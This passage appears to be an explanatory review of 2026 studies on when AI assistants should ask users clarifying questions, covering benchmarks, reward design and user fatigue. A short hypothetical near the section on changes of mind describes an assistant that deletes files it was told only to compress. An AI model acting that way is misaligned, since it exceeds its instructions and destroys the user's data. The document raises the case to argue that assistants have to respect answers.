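The lower figure in each range is for users whose preferences the benchmark had set aside for testing. When given examples of what other people like, REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned model. It also scored about 6 points higher on preferences satisfied than an assistant that always asked, so the number of questions didn't explain that assistant's lower score. Those examples account for about 7 points of REVOIR's score. Splitting the user's preferences into separate parts and updating each independently also helped substantially.

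REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other assistants could ask along the way, which if anything put REVOIR at a disadvantage. But the other methods had no penalty for asking questions, so nothing discouraged them from asking more. More than 40% of the preferences still went unsatisfied. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that becomes useful only after a follow-up.

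### Can a model tell what is missing?

REVOIR adds a procedure to a language model for deciding when to ask. Other researchers have tested how well models recognise missing goals when given much less help.

None of the models in Sikes and Sreedharan's hidden-goal test asked an unprompted question. The researchers generated 500 planning problems about stacking blocks, making sandwiches, delivering packages, and operating rovers and satellites. In each one, a human had two to six goals, and the robot's list was missing at least one of them. The researchers also gave the models a clue, which was the plan that the human expected the robot to follow. If the plan has the robot calibrate a camera, for example, the human probably wants a photograph.

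In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to ask questions first. Another language model, which knew the true goals, played the human and answered the questions. The table shows how often two of the models then named all the true goals and no others.

| Type of problem | Gemma-4-26B: no questions | With questions | Qwen3.5-27B: no questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
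| Sandwiches | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Deliveries | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking questions helped a lot with blocks but made Qwen worse at everything else. One reason is that the models started adding goals the human didn't have. Qwen did this in about 11% of its answers without questions and 36% with them. The simulated human was also unreliable. Sometimes it listed the goals, which left the model nothing to infer, and sometimes it said false things. Some runs timed out, so the columns cover slightly different sets of problems.

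An assistant also has to recognise which requests need a question. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) used 100 online shopping tasks and 100 simulated household tasks, and made half of each set vague. The vague shopping requests lacked details such as a colour, and the vague household requests were ones like "put a mug somewhere". If the assistant asked about a vague task, it got the full request.

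Matsnev points out that an assistant may have low confidence because the task is hard or because the request is vague. Asking the user mainly helps when the request is vague. He therefore had each model separately score its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about what the user wanted before every step. The model had to ask the user a question when its uncertainty about the request was at least 0.5.

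| Model | Shopping: vague tasks it asked about | Shopping: share of its questions on vague tasks | Household: vague tasks it asked about | Household: share of its questions on vague tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11% | 27% | 48% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 70% | 55% | 93% | 59% |
| GLM-4.7 | 83% | 69% | 61% | 74% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 51% | 50% | 74% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26% | 25% | 73% | 71% |

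Each share counts the tasks in which the model asked at least one question. Half of the tasks were vague, so a model that asked at random would score about 50% in the columns on its questions. Two of the five models scored lower than that on the shopping tasks, perhaps partly because even a full shopping request leaves some details open. In the household tasks, the models mostly asked too often, except for GPT-5.1, which was nearly always right to ask when it did but failed to ask about half of the vague requests.

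These results are still better than those of the study's simpler methods, which used a single confidence score. But reporting the extra number seemed to divert the models slightly from the task. The average success rate across all tasks was 28.6% with the simplest method and 27.0% with two numbers. In the failures that Matsnev inspected, the model often spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was vague.

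### Training a model to ask

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model solely to ask questions on behalf of a larger assistant. The assistant handles customer requests with tools that can, for example, look up an order. After each tool call, the small model reads what happened and either asks the user a question or does nothing.

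Its reward is the improvement in its own prediction of the user's true goal:

(1/L) · [ log P(goal | conversation, question, reply) − log P(goal | conversation) ]

L is the length of the written goal in tokens. Silence gets a reward of zero, and a question that only adds irrelevant text can get less than zero. During training, the simulated user gave information only in response to specific, relevant questions, because otherwise the model could have earned the reward with generic questions and never learned to ask good ones.

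The researchers trained the model on retail tasks and tested it with five different assistants on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

| Who asks the questions | Retail success | Airline success | Average | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.8% | 24.5% | 23.6% | 0 |
| Untrained 8-billion-parameter model | 21.9% | 24.0% | 23.0% | 2.6 |
| Trained 1.7-billion-parameter model | 24.2% | 29.9% | 27.3% | 1.2 |

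The untrained model asked twice as many questions as the trained one and did slightly more harm than good. The gain from training is encouraging but small. With 50 airline tasks, a 5.4-point improvement is fewer than three extra successes per assistant.

Rewarding information gain worked here, even though it can also reward pointless questions. The written goals probably contained little besides details that affected the task, so learning more about the goal usually meant learning something useful. Rewarding questions that a language model graded highly worked less well. With one of the assistants, it lowered success on airline tasks to 8.0%, compared with 14.3% without questions.

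Deng and colleagues also gave the same assistant, which ran on Qwen3-8B, the user's full goal from the start. Its average success rate rose only from 15.4% to 18%, so most of its failures had little to do with missing information. How much a user's answer helps depends on how well the assistant can use it. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, gained 6.4 points from the trained model's questions, while Qwen3-8B gained 2.4.

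The researchers also varied the maximum number of questions. The average success rate rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at moderate limits, then levelled off or fell. They think too many questions fill the conversation with text that distracts the assistant. If so, extra questions can lower the success rate even when the user doesn't mind answering them.

### Keeping up with a change of mind

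A user may also state a goal clearly and then change it. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) studies this by turning existing test problems into longer conversations. A simulated user can reveal a new detail ("I am vegan"), revise an old one (a restaurant in Brooklyn instead of New York) or switch to a related task (booking a table). By the last message, the user has arrived at the original problem, so its answer key still applies.

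They tested nine models with six changes per conversation, two of each kind. On school maths problems, every model scored at least 95% when given the whole problem at once, and lost 16 to 22 points in the longer conversations. GPT 5.5 had the following results.

| Task | Everything in one message | After six changes |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 99.0% | 80.5% |
| Database queries | 80.0% | 71.0% |
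| Web search | 65.0% | 57.0% |
| Fixing software | 86.0% | 80.0% |

On the maths problems, switching tasks lowered scores the most. GPT 5.5 scored 96% after two new details, 97% after two revisions and 87.5% after two switches. The software results varied much more between models. DeepSeek V3.2's score didn't fall, while GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 solved no problems. Several models used up their limit of 100 tool calls per message, so these failures don't necessarily mean that the models misunderstood the user.

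Tack and colleagues tried to separate losing track of the goal from failing to act on it. They had GPT 5.1 state the user's current goal after each message. It was right 98% of the time after the user added two details, but only 82% of the time after two switches. In another test, they reminded GPT 5.5 of the user's full current request at every turn. Its score on database queries after switches rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored when the request came in a single message. So some errors remained even when the model didn't have to infer the goal.

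The simulated users followed a script and eventually supplied every detail, so the benchmark tests whether models can keep track of a goal, not whether they ask when they should. Stock phrases also introduced most changes, and real users wouldn't signal them so neatly.

An assistant can also go beyond a request it has understood. Suppose the principal tells it to compress the old files without deleting any, and it deletes some anyway to free more space. Better clarifying questions wouldn't prevent this, because the assistant also has to respect the answers.

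### Options that are too hard to judge

When users can't describe what they want, an assistant can show them something and see how they react. But their reactions are informative only if they can judge what they see. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who receives a sweeping rewrite of their code. The rewrite may be an improvement, but checking it would take so long that the programmer rejects it, even though they might have accepted a smaller change.

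Zhu and colleagues model the probability that a user accepts a proposal as

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ · [ΔV − ρ · g(d)]))

ΔV is how much better the proposal is by the user's own standards, and *d* is how far it departs from the current version. The function *g* turns this distance into the effort of checking, ρ measures how much that effort puts the user off, and κ measures how decisively they respond. A rejection can therefore mean that the proposal was bad or that it was too much work to check.

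In the paper's illustration, a change of size *d* is worth *d* to the user, the effort grows with d², κ is 1 and ρ is 0.5. The table's last column gives the Fisher information, which measures how much one response would reveal about ρ.

| Size of change | Probability of acceptance | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 4 |
| 3 | 18% | 12 |
| 4 | 2% | 4.5 |

An assistant learns little about how much a user can handle by proposing small changes, which everyone can check easily, or very large ones, which almost everyone rejects. It learns the most from a proposal that the user will probably turn down. Zhu and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the effort of checking a change eventually grows much faster than its benefit. An assistant that only tries to get its next proposal accepted therefore misses chances to learn about the user's limits.

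Suppose the assistant on the shared drive proposes a new arrangement for 4,000 folders, and the principal says no. If the assistant assumes that she checked the proposal, it will conclude that she prefers the current arrangement, but she may have refused because checking it was too much work. The assistant could learn more by showing her the new arrangement for ten folders. In simulations, a planner that accounted for the effort of checking and looked two proposals ahead did better than simpler planners when that effort was the main obstacle. The model's weakest assumption is that larger changes are harder to judge, since changing one word in a contract can be harder to assess than reformatting the whole document.

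### Users with no fixed preference

Repeated questions are also pointless if the user has no stable preference to report. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for home assistants that act without waiting for a request. An assistant might estimate a 50% chance that a user wants the blinds closed this afternoon because it has seen her close them on one afternoon out of two, or on 100 out of 200.

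The two cases call for different behaviour. If the assistant initially considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, seeing her close the blinds once more raises its estimate from 50% to 60% in the first case, but only to about 50.2% in the second. After two afternoons, it could learn a lot by asking what she usually prefers, but after 200 it would learn almost nothing.

Asking about the circumstances might still help. She may close the blinds only when she is working at a screen, in which case the assistant would only need to ask whether she is working at one. If her choices still vary after the assistant has allowed for everything it can observe, An and colleagues suggest that it stop looking for a single preferred action. It could alternate between acceptable options, choose whichever is easiest to undo, or ask only when a lot is at stake. The researchers haven't tested these proposals.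 An assistant can't be sure that her choices are inherently variable, because they may depend on something it hasn't thought to observe.

### Too many questions

Users can also get tired of answering questions. An and colleagues suggest letting people set a limit on questions, postpone them, or name times when the assistant mustn't interrupt. REVOIR lets users limit the length of messages, but it applies the same penalty to the tenth question as to the first if both are equally long.

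Suppose instead that the first question in a day burdens the principal by 1 unit, and each later question by 1 unit more than the last. Knowing whether anyone needs the old files is worth 3.8 units per folder, so the assistant asks about the first three folders. A fourth question would be a burden of 4 units, so the assistant compresses the files in the fourth folder without asking. An assistant that planned ahead might skip an early question to save it for a folder where a mistake would matter more.

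Tired people may also answer carelessly, which makes each question less useful just as it becomes more annoying. REVOIR's tests with inattentive users don't capture this, because the simulated user was as likely to dismiss the first question as the last. A real user might answer the first two questions carefully and reply "whatever you think" to the next ten. An assistant that took those replies as confirmation that the files were junk would delete them because she was impatient. It could avoid the problem by asking one broader question at the start, such as whether anyone still uses files from projects that have ended.
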